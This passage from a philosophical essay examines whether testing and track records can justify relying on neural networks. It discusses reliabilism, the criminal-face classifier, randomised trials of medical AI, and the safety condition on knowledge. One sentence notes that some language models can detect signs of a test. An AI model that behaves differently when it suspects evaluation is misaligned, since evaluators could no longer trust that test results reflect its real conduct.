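The second premise may also require the wrong kind of detail. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) defends functional analysis, which Cummins developed to explain an ability by breaking it down into simpler ones. Solving a word problem, for instance, might consist of finding the quantities, choosing the operations and doing the arithmetic. The essay argues that such an analysis can meet Craver's standards for good explanations without being mechanistic. Długosz and colleagues' suggestion that phi-2 fails because of weak arithmetic is a small example of such an analysis, since it came from testing but goes beyond the recorded results.

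Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard. They distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one that also matches its intermediate steps. They compare the internal values the explanation predicts at each layer with the network's actual values. "Add the numbers and take the remainder" matches all the outputs of the network that adds modulo 113, but only the account with circles comes close to matching its steps.

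They also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, which Williams and colleagues doubt. One biologist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple step, while another explains it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Both describe mechanisms, and which description is more useful depends on the question. Williams and colleagues therefore see no need to worry when sparse autoencoders divide a network's activity into broader or narrower features depending on the settings. Researchers could make progress on this disagreement by using rival descriptions to predict the effects of new interventions. The results would favour a single ideal explanation if one description consistently did better for every purpose, and Williams and colleagues' view if the best description varied with the purpose.

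The original argument is still right that a generalisation from tests doesn't, by itself, show what produces a network's successes or why its outputs are right. But such a generalisation may explain why the network succeeded in one case and failed in another, and several of them together can support an explanation of how the network works.

### Relying on what nobody has explained

People don't need to understand a network if they can check its outputs. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) mentions networks that suggest new drugs or materials for laboratories to test. A suggestion that fails in the laboratory wastes some work. Checking is often impractical for systems that must act immediately, such as vehicle controls. Checking outputs also doesn't show what a network missed, which is what a bank needs to know if it must report every suspicious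 payment.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) defends computational reliabilism for such cases. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Applied to algorithms, it holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system produced it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. On this view, justification doesn't require tracing how the algorithm reached its output.

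Reliability here means a tendency to succeed over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't occurred. A self-driving car with a perfect record in Arizona might still be unreliable if the appropriate range includes driving in snow, where it would usually fail.

Durán proposes three groups of evidence for this tendency: technical performance, which includes accuracy, careful handling of data and protection against known kinds of failure; the scientific and expert knowledge that went into the system; and scrutiny by other scientists. For example, BenevolentAI, a system that searches a network of facts about diseases, genes and drugs, suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. One researcher warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the discussion that followed helped establish which patients the suggestion was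 sound for.

The theory has gaps, as Durán acknowledges. It has no rule for weighing conflicting evidence, so two careful people could assess the same system and reach opposite verdicts. Researchers could improve the theory by recording the evidence for many systems before their release and then checking which kinds of evidence best predicted failures in use. If expert involvement, for instance, didn't improve predictions once accuracy was known, there would be less reason to count it as separate evidence of reliability.

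### A network that classified faces as criminal

Durán's main example shows why accuracy on a test is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its AUC was 0.954. Durán treats this as the share of faces the network classified correctly, but an AUC is the share of pairs, each with one face from each category, that the network ranks in the right order. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was genuine.

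The check shows that the network had found something in the photographs that correlated with the original labels. But it doesn't show whether this was a real sign of criminality or a shortcut, because random labels are unrelated to either. The network used features such as the curve of the mouth. If the people in one group of photographs were more likely to be smiling, it could have scored well by detecting smiles.

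Durán rejects the network mainly because Wu and Zhang ignored what researchers know about crime when they built it. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and they gave no good reason to think that a face reveals it. Durán adds that listing the features the network used wouldn't justify its outputs. This is right, but such a list could still give people a reason to reject the outputs, for instance if it showed that the network relied on smiles.

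The example also reveals an ambiguity in Durán's definition, because people have to settle what an output means before they can say whether the system is reliable. Suppose the network stayed highly accurate on new photographs from every source. If "criminal" meant only that a person had a conviction, most of its outputs would be true and the system would seem reliable, even though it ignored criminology. If the word meant that the person was criminal by nature, no number of matches with court records would show that the outputs were true.

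### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI should be treated similarly. Ratti and Zuchowski explain his comparison in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* Knowledge about drugs often consists of associations between a treatment and an outcome, with little theory and no clear account of the mechanism. The same is true of neural networks. Randomised trials can still show that a drug works, so they might do the same for a network.

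Researchers have begun to run such trials. One in Sweden randomly assigned the scans of 80,033 women having breast screening either to two human readers or to one supported by an AI system. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection in the two groups and a much lower workload for the staff who used AI. The researchers didn't need to know how the network recognised a tumour to measure these results.

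A trial can also reveal a danger that testing on past records misses. Durán describes a network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but it reflected the different care these patients had been receiving. If a hospital used the rating to send them home, they would lose that care and their risk would rise. A randomised trial could reveal this harm, but someone who knew that asthma lowered the network's estimate could have seen the problem before any patient was in danger.

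Ratti and Zuchowski support the comparison with medicine only as a guide to research. Drugs and networks both lack well-understood mechanisms, but it doesn't follow that the same kind of trial will work for both. Drug trials establish a suitable dose, which patients benefit, what else they can take and which outcomes improve, not that a drug works in general. Outside those limits the evidence is weaker, and a doctor has to judge whether a patient is similar enough to the people in the trial. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to document a network's limits in the same way, including its training data, users, equipment and purpose.

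Networks differ from drugs in ways that make those limits harder to find. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, and human bodies work in broadly similar ways. A network may depend on the make of scanner or on how staff fill in a form, and nobody may know this until the network fails somewhere else. Developers can retrain a network after the trial, whereas changing a drug's molecule makes it a new drug. Some language models can also detect signs of a test.

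Trials of one unchanged system in very different hospitals would help show how serious these differences are, and finding similar benefits would give London's comparison a lot of support. The drop in accuracy of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan is a reason for caution, though that study measured predictions and not patients' health. Even in medicine, researchers disagree about how much trials can replace knowledge of mechanisms.

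### How much a track record can justify

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but denies that past success is enough to justify it. Networks that perform equally well in tests can behave differently in use, and the world often contains more extreme events than a sample suggests. Since scientists can't inspect a network's reasoning, they can't easily tell which of the equally successful networks will still perform well in use.

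The first reason counts mainly against applying a result to a new setting or to another copy of the network. If testers sample inputs from the usage distribution and test the exact network that people will use, other networks with the same score don't make the estimate less accurate.

Extreme events are a bigger problem for estimates of harm than for estimates of the failure rate. Each test result is either 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies however strange the inputs are. But the cost of a failure may have no such limit. Suppose most failures cost $10 and one in 10,000 costs $10 million. The average failure costs about $1,010, but a tester who sees 100 failures has a 1% chance of seeing an expensive one, and will usually put the average at $10. A good estimate of how often a network fails may therefore be a poor guide to how much harm it will do.

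Scorzato argues that no estimate of error is free of assumptions. However much data people collect, infinitely many models fit it and make different predictions about new cases. For example, developers can add almost any prediction to a neural network's training data, and a large enough network can fit that too. Physicists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before they found conditions in which the laws fail. Scorzato concludes that people need to be able to interpret a model before they can plausibly assess its reliability, and that statistics alone can't replace interpretation.

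Estimating a network's reliability requires assumptions, but they don't all have to be about how the network works. We can estimate an email filter's accuracy this month by testing it on a sample of the month's emails, assuming the sample is random. Extending the estimate to next year requires assuming either that the emails will stay similar or that the filter will stay accurate if they change. Understanding how the filter works could support the second assumption, but regular retesting would make both less important.

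Researchers could test Scorzato's conclusion by having two teams predict when networks will fail in new settings, one using only test records and the other also studying the networks' internal workings. If the second team consistently predicted failures better, there would be good reason to require such studies before people rely on a network in unfamiliar conditions. If it did no better, the case for requiring them would be weak, at least with current methods.

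### Right answers for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that people should trust a network only if its outputs give them knowledge, which takes more than reliability. If a clock stopped at 8:14 and someone happens to look at it at 8:14, they will have a true belief about the time but won't know the time. Similarly, if one bus company runs 80% of a city's buses, it is probably responsible when an unidentified bus causes a crash, but a court shouldn't convict it on that basis alone.

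Vandenburgh applies this to networks using a condition that philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. For example, a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied partly on the space above patients' shoulders, which differed between the two collections that supplied the images. The network's answer about a patient could be correct but unsafe, because the network might have given the same answer for a healthy patient in the same position. The network did worse on artificial images that combined healthy lungs with the backgrounds of COVID-19 images.

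Safety also depends on where people use the network. Suppose it detects every case of COVID-19, misidentifies every case of SARS as COVID-19, and makes no other errors. In a hospital with 100 COVID-19 patients and one SARS patient, about 99% of its positive results are correct. If the hospital has 50 SARS patients instead, only about 67% are correct. Even a correct positive result is unsafe in the second case, because the patient could easily have had SARS.

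The condition doesn't require a full explanation of the network. Vandenburgh's own example is a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1, given x and an irrelevant number y that is also 0 or 1. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. The irrelevant y enters the calculation, but it never changes the answer, so every answer is safe. Someone who looked only at which inputs the model uses might wrongly reject it.

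This makes Vandenburgh's objection less of a threat to testing than it first appears. Testers can often alter the input to check whether the output would have changed in a similar case. But they have to decide which cases are similar. Moving a patient a few centimetres is a small change in the world but alters a large share of the pixels. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the two images would be identical, although the situations would be very different.

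Durán's version of reliability covers cases that haven't occurred, which brings it close to safety. But when a network is right in nearly all cases and could easily have been wrong in this one, Durán could accept its output because the system is reliable overall, while Vandenburgh would not. More tests can show how often such cases arise and whether a network can identify them and leave them to a person, but they can't establish how much certainty someone needs before acting.

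### Decisions that affect other people

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people who use machine learning tend to assume a form of reliabilism, and that reliability isn't enough when a decision requires moral justification. It proposes a "wrapper" of robust human processes around a network's outputs. For instance, a court that used a network to help decide who stays in prison might give each prisoner a hearing before a judge who could overrule the network.

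A mechanistic account wouldn't meet this need on its own. Engineers might trace how a network turned a prisoner's postcode into a high risk score, but a decision to keep the prisoner in jail because of that score could still be unfair, because nobody should be imprisoned for where they live. The account would help the prisoner challenge the decision, but the objection to the decision comes from a moral standard.

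A human process can also fail. A hearing adds little protection if judges almost always accept the network's recommendation. Researchers could measure this by giving judges cases in which some recommendations are known to be wrong, then counting how many wrong recommendations they overturn and how many sound ones they reject. This would show whether hearings catch mistakes, but people would still have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable when a mistake can take away someone's freedom.
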